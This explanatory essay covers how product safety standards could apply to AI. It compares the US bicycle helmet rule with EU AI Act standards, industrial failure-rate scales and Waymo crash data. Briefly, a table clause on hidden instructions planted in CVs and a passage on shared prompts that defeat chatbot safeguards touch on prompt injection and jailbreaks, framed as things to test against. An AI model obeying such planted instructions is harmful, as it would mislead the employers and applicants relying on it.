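# AI product safety standards: what they would cover and how they could be set

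## What is a product safety standard, and how would one apply to AI?

A product safety standard is a written set of requirements and tests that a product must meet, or that buyers and regulators expect it to meet, before it goes on sale and while people use it. Toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery all have such standards. Governments and standards bodies are now trying to write them for artificial intelligence, though the approach only partly suits it.

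The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, formally define a standard as a document that the participants have agreed on by consensus, that a recognised body has approved, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) uses this definition. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, distinguishes standards from guidance that a government agency writes on its own authority. Lawyers often use the word more loosely. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) defines a standard as any agreed-upon way of doing something, including the custom of driving on one side of the road.

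Standards are voluntary unless a law makes them mandatory, though a supplier may have little choice if an insurer or a large customer insists on one.

### The bicycle helmet rule

The American rule for bicycle helmets, 16 CFR 1203, is a simple example. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for consumer goods, started from a hazard it could measure. *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998), the commission's notice of the final rule, reports that 907 cyclists died in the United States in 1993 and that about 60% of bicycle deaths involved a head injury. In 1996, emergency rooms treated an estimated 566,400 bicycle injuries, about 30% of them to the head or face. The notice also presents evidence that helmets work. In a study of about 3,400 injured cyclists around Seattle, wearing a helmet was associated with a 69% lower risk of head injury and a 74% lower risk of severe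 brain injury.

The rule requires a helmet to soften a blow to the head, to stay on in a fall and to leave the rider's side vision clear. Each requirement has its own test, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* describes the one for impact. A tester takes eight helmets of the same model and size and keeps two at room temperature, two in the cold (−17 to −13 °C), two in the heat (47 to 53 °C) and two under water, for at least four hours. The tester then fixes each helmet to a headform, a dummy head with an accelerometer inside, and drops it onto a steel anvil. The drop is about 2 metres onto a flat anvil and about 1.2 metres onto a rounded or kerb-shaped one. The tester drops four of the helmets four times each, on different spots, and the other four once each, onto the kerb-shaped anvil.

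A helmet fails if the headform's peak acceleration exceeds 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity, in any drop. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), it fails if any permitted combination of impact site, anvil, order of impacts and conditioning produces a failure. The agency looks for the worst case, so a manufacturer cannot pass by choosing favorable conditions.

Helmets must also carry a label warning that no helmet protects against every impact and that a helmet may have lost its protection after a knock, even if it shows no damage. A second label certifies that the helmet complies with the federal standard. The manufacturer or importer issues this certificate based on a testing programme, and must be able to hand over the test records within 48 hours. This is a simple form of conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets the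 requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. Subpart B*, selling a helmet that fails the standard is an offence even if its certification was valid.

The agency proposed a limit of 250 g for children under five, tested with a lighter headform, but dropped the idea and kept the limit at 300 g. It modelled the foam liner as a spring. For impact speed v, liner stiffness k and head mass m, the peak acceleration is v√(k/m) and the distance the liner crushes is v√(m/k). The product of the two is v², whatever the stiffness, so a lower peak always requires the liner to crush further. At the flat-anvil speed of 6.2 metres per second, the liner crushes about 13 mm at a peak of 300 g and about 16 mm at 250 g. A softer liner therefore protects better in a mild crash, but in a severe one it "bottoms out" sooner and stops protecting. The maker can prevent this by thickening the helmet,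 but people may not wear a bulky one.

Which effect matters more depends on how children crash, and the agency did not know that. The one study that compared helmet damage with injuries found no deformation in 40% of the helmets and catastrophic damage in 7%, but it did not separate out children under five. So the agency kept the voluntary standards' figure, which is based mainly on what adult heads tolerate. The agency also left out a test for rotational injury, where the head twists. When one commenter asked for a future test, the agency promised only to keep reviewing the research. According to *Documents on the CPSC Bicycle Helmet Standard*, the agency has modified the standard once since 1998, through a letter interpreting its language on projections.

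### From voluntary standard to binding rule

The 300 g limit was in use long before it was law. Three private bodies, the American National Standards Institute, ASTM and the Snell Memorial Foundation, had published voluntary helmet standards. In June 1994 Congress passed the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act, which named a standard from each body and required every helmet made after 16 March 1995 to meet at least one of them, or another that the agency approved. Compliance was now compulsory, but private committees had written the standards. The Act also required the agency to write a single federal standard based on them, which replaced them for helmets made after 10 March 1999.

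The private standards lost their legal force at that last step. A medical centre asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to accept Snell certification as proof of compliance, but the commission refused because Congress had wanted one national standard. This sequence, from voluntary standard to standard named in a law to binding technical rule, is common, though many standards stay voluntary.

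Product safety standards are meant to prevent injuries, and liability law decides who pays when injuries happen anyway. Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Strict product liability covers harm caused by a defective product and doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. Both can apply to the same accident. For example, a European car-crash victim may have a negligence claim against the driver and, if the car had a defect, a strict product liability claim against the manufacturer. In the United States, pre-emption complicates this because federal law can displace state law, including lawsuits under it.

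### Three kinds of standard

The helmet rule contains different sorts of requirement that AI policy debates often run together.

The 300 g limit is a performance standard because it sets a result that the product must achieve. The instructions for conditioning, dropping and measuring would be a test-method standard if published separately, because they specify how to measure but not what reading is good enough. A test method also takes work to get right. The agency had seven laboratories test the same three helmet models to find out whether two common types of drop rig gave different readings. The readings did not differ significantly under the test conditions that the final rule allows, and the rule accepts both types. The rule also requires laboratories to check their equipment by dropping an aluminium sphere onto a rubber pad, and the reading must be between 380 and 425 g.

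A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its work, such as how it finds and handles risks. The helmet rule includes only a little of this, by requiring a testing programme and records. The most prominent AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is of this kind, and NIST describes it as sometimes viewed as a flagship of the main international AI committee. A company could follow such a standard faithfully and still sell a product that fails often, because the standard does not specify how well the product must perform.

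The same committee is also developing test methods for AI. Its ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI systems has two parts on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Another document, ISO/IEC 4213, covers "performance metrics" for tasks such as classification. Despite the name, it is a test-method standard in the sense used here, because testers use the metrics to count errors and somebody else has to decide how many are too many.

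The AI equivalent of the 300 g limit is much harder to find. Lane, citing a NIST plan, reports that relatively few of the committee's projects have dealt with measurement, and none with monitoring how AI already in use affects society. Hurwitz and Lu also find that management frameworks are multiplying faster than settled engineering norms. They call AI standards unusually early, while NIST describes them as trailing the technology. Both are right, because AI products are already on sale but standards committees don't yet have the kind of accident record that helmet committees had after years of crashes.

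### How the idea reached AI policy

In February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded in its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* that product safety law already applied to products containing AI but had gaps. In April 2021 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the first draft of what became the EU AI Act in 2024. It had considered options ranging from a voluntary label to requirements for every AI system, and chose mandatory requirements for "high-risk" systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

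Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the draft's wording came from a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product safety laws, and that its main enforcers, the market surveillance authorities, already worked in that field. The draft also followed the usual structure of product safety law. It set broad legal duties on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, required a conformity assessment before sale, and relied on harmonised standards, which are technical standards with a special legal effect in the EU, to fill in the detail.

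The draft AI Act extended the scope of product safety law, which had mostly dealt with death, injury and property damage caused by movable goods. Such goods can only be in one place at a time. De Graaf and Veldt (2022), in *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability*, noted that the draft also covered software running on servers outside Europe, such as a program in the United States that ranks job applicants for a European employer, and aimed to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

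### Model, system and product

Unlike someone testing a helmet, someone testing AI has to specify whether they are testing the model, the AI system or the product. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models together with the software that feeds them data and acts on their output, and the product is what somebody buys.

De Graaf and Veldt give the example of an insulin pump that communicates over the internet with AI software in another country, which determines how much insulin the patient gets and when. The model would turn readings into a dose, the system would also include the software that collects the readings and sends back the instruction, and the product would be the pump. A test of the model alone could miss a faulty sensor or a dropped connection. It could also overstate the danger if the pump has a hard cap on the dose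 that would catch the model's worst mistakes. Under the European Commission's 2021 draft, new requirements would address risks specific to the AI system, while existing laws on machinery, toys or medical devices would cover the safety of the finished product.

### Where AI strains the pattern

A trained model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody specifies in advance everything it will do, and it may go wrong where the data are thin. The European Commission gave the example of fruit-picking robots whose software classified objects correctly more than 90% of the time, yet might still injure a person or an animal because of a gap in the data. A system like that could never pass under the helmet rule, where a single bad drop is enough to fail. A standard for it has to state a tolerable failure rate and the range of situations over which to measure that rate. Three anvils and four conditioning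 environments cover most of what happens to a helmet, but no comparable list exists for a system that people can use in almost any setting.

**A standard has to define which products it covers.** In its second draft, the helmet agency widened the definition of a bicycle helmet to include any headgear that people might foreseeably use as one. The manufacturer Bell Sports objected that this would cover football and baseball helmets, and the agency narrowed the definition to headgear marketed for cycling, openly or by implication. The 2021 AI proposal made a similar choice, classifying systems by intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". That works for a product with a declared use, but less well for a model that a hundred companies build into different products, or for a general-purpose tool that the buyer configures. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a loophole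 in the draft's ban on manipulative systems, since a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the harmful purpose to the customer.

**Changes after sale.** A helmet changes in a crash, and its label tells the owner to replace it afterwards. An AI product may change because its maker sends an update or because it keeps learning from its users. The law firm Cooley, summarising a 2022 report for the UK's product safety office, noted that the rules don't match this pattern because they concentrate on compliance when a product goes on the market. The European Commission's answer in 2020 was to treat a minor update like maintenance, but to recognise that a substantial one may create a new product that must be assessed again. Railway law already does something similar for modified vehicles. It is much less clear where to draw the line for a model that its developer retrains every few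 weeks. Updates can also make products safer. In 2017 a smartphone maker remotely cut the battery capacity of its recalled phones to zero, which made them unusable.

Non-physical harms such as distress, dependence and unfair treatment can't be measured with an instrument the way an accelerometer measures a blow to the head. The European Commission observed that EU law defines a safe product by its risk to health, which includes mental wellbeing, but that in practice people still took "safety" to mean physical safety. It wanted the law to mention mental health explicitly, and its main example was humanoid robots caring for elderly people. Products can also cause harm indirectly. Iceland once reported a children's smartwatch to the EU's product alert system because its security was so weak that a stranger could have used it to track or contact the child wearing it, although the watch itself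 could not hurt the child.

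## What would an AI safety standard have to contain?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) contains the most detailed official list of subjects for AI standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to cover ten subjects in standards for high-risk AI systems, which include AI for hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The EU AI Act places most of the duties for such systems on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

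### The ten subjects

The Commission wants the standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria" where possible, along with methods for checking them. In other words, two strangers should be able to check the same clause and agree on the answer. Take a program that ranks job applicants. If a committee had to write one checkable clause for it on each subject, the result might look like this:

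| Subject | Failure it guards against | A clause someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider overlooks a danger, or notices it and does nothing | For every hazard on file, the provider names a control, a person in charge and a test of the control |
| Data quality and governance | The program learns from data that contain errors or leave people out | In a random sample of training records, no more than a stated share have errors |
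| Logging | Nobody can work out later why an applicant lost out | For any application in the past year, an inspector can recover the input, the score and the model version |
| Transparency | An employer uses the program for jobs it doesn't suit | The instructions name the types of job the provider tested, with the error rate for each |
| Human oversight | Recruiters approve whatever the program suggests | In a trial with planted mistakes, recruiters catch at least a stated share |
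| Accuracy | The program picks the wrong people | On applications it has never seen, the program matches an expert panel at least as often as the provider declares |
| Robustness | Trivial changes alter the outcome | Changing the layout of CVs moves no more than a stated share of applicants on or off the shortlist |
| Cybersecurity | Someone manipulates the program on purpose | Hidden instructions in a CV don't raise its score in any of a fixed set of attacks |
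| Quality management | Good rules exist but nobody follows them | For each update, the provider can show who approved it and which tests it passed |
| Conformity assessment | The provider declares compliance without a real check | An assessor reruns a sample of the provider's tests and gets results within a stated margin |

Checking the clauses on oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requires running the program, but an inspector could check those on risk management and quality management without running it. Several clauses also contain a number that someone still has to set.

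The Commission explained only a few of the subjects in any detail. It defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform its intended task, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The difference matters most when the system is looking for something rare. If only one applicant in a hundred is suitable, a program that rejects everybody is right 99% of the time but finds no suitable applicants.

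The best measure also depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop that uses AI to spot shoplifters may prefer to catch nearly all of them and accept some false alerts. The Commission therefore wants providers to choose suitable measures, declare the level their system reaches and validate it.

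On most other subjects, including data, logging and robustness, the request does little more than require the standards bodies to cover everything in the relevant part of the Act.

### The first finished standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard from this request. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard is not specific to any sector.

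Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) describe the standard's contents in detail in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*. All three work for BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification and training, so they have an interest in companies adopting the standard.

EN 18286 has two layers. One covers the organisation, including management responsibility, planning and staff competence, and the other covers each AI system from conception to retirement. The provider must have a strategy for complying with the EU AI Act and set requirements for each system. It must also verify and validate the system, manage its data, document it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

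EN 18286 also redefines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, the word means how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A hiring program that unlawfully screens out older applicants might satisfy employers, but it would not meet the EN 18286 definition.

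Naderi and colleagues stress that EN 18286 is not a risk management system or a procedure for assessing whether a product conforms, and that it doesn't replace existing sector-specific quality systems. A provider that follows EN 18286 fully still needs other sources for detailed rules on risk, data or robustness. The Commission requires every harmonised standard to include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act and names the relevant requirements it leaves out.

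### The drafts

The rules on risk are in CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026. The provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk, given the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse. It then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and reduces the risks that are too high.

The draft includes a "hierarchy of risk control". *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the usual order for such a hierarchy in machinery and medical devices, which is to make the design itself safer, then add guards, then warn the user. For the hiring program, that might mean removing an input that stands in for age before resorting to a warning in the manual. The provider then judges the remaining risks, first one by one and then together, and keeps collecting information once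 the system is on sale.

The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two providers of similar hiring programs could therefore set different limits and both comply, if each could justify its choice.

The logging draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, is more concrete. A system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the extent of the logging depends on the hazards. An event can be something that should have happened but didn't, such as a sensor reading that never arrived. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. Separate clauses on remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of passers-by against a watchlist, cover the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the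 people who reviewed the result. An inspector can check much of this by reading the logs.

Work on accuracy and robustness is at an earlier stage. The two were originally to share Part 2 of the series that begins with logging, but the numbering has since changed. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the original plan as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements that apply to every sector, plus a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications.

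Part 2 now covers transparency and Part 3 covers human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on AI standards in Luxembourg and elsewhere. DIN dates the start of work on a separate Part 4 for accuracy to August 2026. The data sheet, from July, lists no European draft with "robustness" in its title, but it does list drafts on cybersecurity (prEN 18282), bias (prEN 18283) and conformity assessment (prEN 18285).

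Another draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. Its drafters had little earlier work to build on. Pouget and Zuhdi cite a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights which found that discussions of AI often call for "high quality data" without defining the term, and that the field had no standard way of describing a dataset.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI published in 2023, covers some of the same ground as EN 18286. Auditors use ISO/IEC 42001 to check whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, and EN 18286 to check whether a provider's management system keeps each AI product in line with EU law.

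Naderi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act overlap heavily on leadership, planning and documentation, but much less on controls for individual products. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and a company can choose which of its data controls to apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission ordered a new standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's.

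The other document is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance organised under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Pouget and Zuhdi group it with the international standards on risk management, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. A company that follows any of the three has to document the consequences of risks and decide which risks are acceptable, but Pouget and Zuhdi think none of them offers meaningful guidance on how to do this for fundamental rights.

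EN 18286 is a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. The European risk draft and the NIST framework are similar, since they also describe how an organisation should work. The Luxembourg sheet lists several test-method standards in preparation, including prEN 18281 for computer vision and ISO/IEC 23282 for language systems. The logging draft comes closest to a performance standard because it sets requirements for the system itself, but logging a harmful decision doesn't prevent it. The scopes of these documents include no limit comparable to the bicycle helmet rule's 300 g.

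The Commission's request is ambiguous on this point. It describes harmonised standards in general as "performance-based", but its detailed requirements also allow specifications based on processes or methods.

### Rules for the maker or rules for the product?

Pouget and Zuhdi's main criticism is that AI standards concentrate on governance, transparency and human control and stay vague about technical requirements. They contrast this with the Commission's own specification for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19, which sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should run the test, what to record and the thresholds for acceptance.

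Industrial safety standards also require more safety work for more dangerous systems. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, an engineer assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" based on what would happen if the system failed. A table lists the measures for each level. Carmakers and makers of medical software use similar schemes.

AI standards often lack that link. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from a large engineering association, has five tiers that an assessor can check objectively. But the tiers aren't tied to risk, so a company can't tell which one its product needs. When the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

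Part of the difficulty is technical. An engineer can check each component of conventional software against its specification and then check the combination. Pouget and Zuhdi compare a machine-learning system to a human body rather than an engine, because people learn about its behaviour mostly by testing it. For this reason, the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems.

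Some of the vagueness is also deliberate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights, and Pouget and Zuhdi report that standards writers felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority to decide how much risk to each was acceptable. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the European Commission itself write the guidance on acceptable risk.

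These criticisms date from March 2024, two years before the current drafts went out for comment. The risk draft largely confirms them, because it still lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. The logging draft is a partial exception. Calling the rest "paperwork" would also be a little unfair, since monitoring and incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

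*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) defends the general approach, arguing that a single standard covering every sector can't contain meaningful thresholds because the tolerance for error depends on the use. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses. Logs adequate for a shop's chatbot wouldn't be enough to investigate a police system.

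They propose that general standards define the methods and the kinds of evidence, and that sector standards, or "profiles", add the metrics, operating conditions and pass marks. A hospital profile and a railway profile could use the same family of robustness tests with different thresholds, so laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise. Bisconti has a stake in the outcome. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists him as a chair on the transparency draft.

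The same model can give different outputs to the same input, which complicates testing. Bisconti and Galisai propose that a standard should require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. For example, if a laboratory ran a test ten times and the miss rate was always between 4% and 5%, the result would be reproducible even if the individual answers varied. The laboratory would report that spread and also repeat the test under changes that mimic real use.

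This explains well why the general standards contain so few numbers, but it is a weaker defence of the present situation, because somebody still has to write the profiles. The Commission's request permits sector-specific requirements but mostly doesn't make them mandatory. At a minimum, the Commission wants the standards to offer a range of technical options that a provider can assess for its own system, and Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards did not yet provide even this.

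Some sectors are also better prepared than others. Medical regulators have long experience of weighing benefits against risks, and a profile for clinical AI could build on their methods. A committee writing a profile for hiring would have much less to build on. Bisconti and Galisai warn that even where a profile exists, the sector's regulator and the AI regulator may each assume that the other is checking a particular control.

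Tamponi and colleagues also favour layers, but worry that fixed standards will go out of date. They would add a shared repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute new methods and lessons from experience. This could keep the tests current, although providers have an interest in proposing easy ones.

### From legal text to test: robustness in two uses

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. As Tamponi and colleagues point out, it gives no metrics or thresholds.

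The standards available so far don't help much. By late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report on neural networks (the type of model behind most modern AI). Its entry in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* describes it as background on existing methods. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the report defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, a definition no system could meet if taken literally.

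To turn that into a test, someone has to decide what must stay stable, which changes the system must withstand, and how much performance it may lose.

A program that reads CT scans and tells a hospital which patients to see first should keep its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) stable. Changes that could affect them include a different scanner model, a lower radiation dose or a larger patient. A tester could collect scans with confirmed diagnoses for each of these changes, run the program on each group and compare the results with its normal performance. Under a standard modelled on the helmet rule, the program would fail if its results for any one group fell below the minimum, however good its average was.

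Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a clinical profile should also specify the disease's prevalence, or how common it is among the patients. Suppose a program's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If 100 of 1,000 patients at one hospital are ill, the program flags 90 of them along with 90 healthy people, so half of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 are ill at a second hospital, the same program flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. Doctors at the second hospital may soon start to ignore it.

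They would also require the program's confidence estimates to be accurate across demographic groups. Among patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% should have it, both among the young and among the old.

The program that ranks job applicants takes text as input, so it should be tested with typos, synonyms and differences in style. A tester could take a thousand applications, make several versions of each and count how many applicants move on or off the shortlist. Tamponi and colleagues describe a stricter measure from language research, the "maximal safe radius", which is how far someone can alter the words of a text before the system's answer might change. Deliberate manipulation needs its own tests, because an applicant trying to fool the program will look for the specific change that works.

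Even the list of harmless changes depends on the job. A typo probably shouldn't matter for a warehouse worker, but it might reasonably count against a proofreader.

The hiring test also has no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The test can show that the program is consistent but not that it is accurate, since a program that gave every applicant the same score would also be consistent. A hiring standard would therefore need an accuracy requirement as well as a robustness requirement, and the people writing it would first have to agree on what makes a ranking good.

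## How could a standard decide how safe is safe enough?

A committee can decide how safe is safe enough in three ways. It can set an absolute limit on the failure rate. It can require the product to be at least as safe as something people already accept, such as a human driver. Or it can require the maker to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use.

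All three require someone to make a value judgement. Statistics can show whether a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but not whether that rate is tolerable. Even the methods of measurement are unsettled. Tamponi and colleagues note that the EU AI Act acknowledges that benchmarks for accuracy and robustness are still lacking.

### Proving a failure rate

Suppose a standard allows a chatbot one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, and a laboratory runs n test conversations without finding any. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of finding no dangerous answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory wants n large enough that a chatbot exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

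After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show at that confidence level that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a developer would need 29,956 tests with no failures, according to the exact formula.

Makers of pacemakers and heart valves already use this formula to check the systems that inspect their products for defects. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) gives typical values for high-risk inspections of 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which means the system must check 299 defective items without missing any. A good factory may not have that many, so best practice allows artificial defects when real ones are unavailable.

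The formula assumes that no conversation in the test produces a dangerous answer. If one does, the laboratory needs about 47,400 conversations to reach the same conclusion, and if two do, it needs about 63,000.

The test can also reject systems that are safer than the limit requires. A chatbot that fails once in 20,000 conversations fails half as often as the limit allows, but it would get through 30,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a developer would have to get the failure rate down to about one in 285,000 conversations, far below the published limit.

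Even a chatbot that meets the limit may do a lot of harm if enough people use it. At ten million conversations a day, one failure in 10,000 means 1,000 failures a day. To show that there is no more than one failure a day, the laboratory would need 30 million tests without a failure, which equals three days of real use. Only software could grade that many answers, and software makes mistakes. If it misses half of the dangerous answers, the laboratory needs 60 million tests.

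### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three requires independent tests, but test writers often create more tests by rewording the same situations. If 300 situations are each worded 100 ways, and the wording never affects whether the chatbot fails, the 30,000 tests count as only 300 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1% instead of 0.01%. A standard could count situations instead of prompts to avoid this error.

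The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of conversations are of a kind missing from the test set, such as those in a rare dialect, and the chatbot fails in one out of 20 of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, or 5,000 failures a day at ten million conversations, even though there were none in testing. Randomly sampling real conversations would help, but that isn't possible before the product goes on sale.

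Deliberate misuse is harder to handle because attackers look for inputs that make the system fail. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards might never turn up in a billion ordinary conversations, but once somebody posts it online, anyone can use it. A failure rate per conversation is therefore a poor measure of this risk. A standard could instead require that skilled testers try to break the system for a set number of hours without success, although this measures how hard an attack is to find, not how often one will happen.

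Finally, the result applies only to the version the laboratory tested. Strictly speaking, an update resets the count to zero, because retraining to fix one behaviour can change others.

### Failure rates in industrial safety

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic control systems, assigns failure rates to its four safety integrity levels. It uses one scale for functions that run continuously or often, such as controlling a car's brakes, and another for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve.

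| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

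The two scales matter because the same failure rate can be excellent for one product and poor for another. A shutdown valve that fails one time in 10,000 and is needed once a year will fail about once in 10,000 years. If the chatbot with ten million daily conversations failed in one of every 10,000, it would fail about every minute and a half.

Engineers calculate these rates from records of how often each component fails and from the way the components back each other up, because testing the finished system would take too long. Even the loosest rate at level 4 would take 300 million hours without a failure to prove, or about 34,000 years for one machine. If two channels each fail one time in 1,000, independently, both fail together one time in a million. But if 5% of those failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as a power cut, the pair fails about one time in 20,000. IEC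 61508 requires engineers to allow for such common causes. Two AI models that learned from the same data probably have many more of them than two valves do, so a second model is a less reliable backup.

These calculations cover random hardware faults. Software doesn't wear out, and IEC 61508 gives no formula for how often it will fail. Instead, the standard relies on the measures it lists for each level, on the theory that careful development leaves fewer mistakes. This approach suits trained models badly because their learned behaviour has no detailed specification to check it against.

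ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards directly. In Class II, they can't fully apply those standards, but other methods can cover what is missing. In Class III, no known methods are enough. The report also sorts uses of AI by how much influence the AI has, from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on one.

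A maker can therefore reduce the burden of proof by giving the AI less power. One arrangement in the report puts a simpler supervisor around the AI to keep its output within safe limits, as a hard cap on the dose would in the insulin pump described earlier. The maker then has to prove that the cap is reliable, which conventional engineering can do, and has less to prove about the model. This works for insulin because a safe dose range exists, but it wouldn't work for a chatbot's advice, where nobody can specify a safe range in advance.

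TR 5469 is only guidance. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to turn the approach into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples.

### Comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars are the best test of a comparative limit, since millions of people also drive and the police record many of their crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

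| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the most serious category, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. They are Waymo's own, but the company takes the crashes from reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applied the approach to the first 56.7 million driverless miles.

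Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Because companies had to report even trivial contact, they read accounts of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22% met that test, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

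The evidence that these cars crash less than people do is strong, but it is less clear what number a standard should take from it. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The first figure covers crashes reported to the police across the whole urban area. The second gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, and adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The two figures also cover different periods. Both methods are defensible, but a limit of "half the human rate" would be about 0.6 using the first figure and 3.4 using the second. A standard would therefore have to specify how to calculate the human rate, as well as the percentage.

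The standard would also have to specify which human drivers to use for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't by itself make a driverless service "safe". A stricter benchmark would be a sober driver watching the road. Waymo already uses a model of such a driver when it tests collision avoidance, but nobody knows how many miles real drivers cover in that state, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

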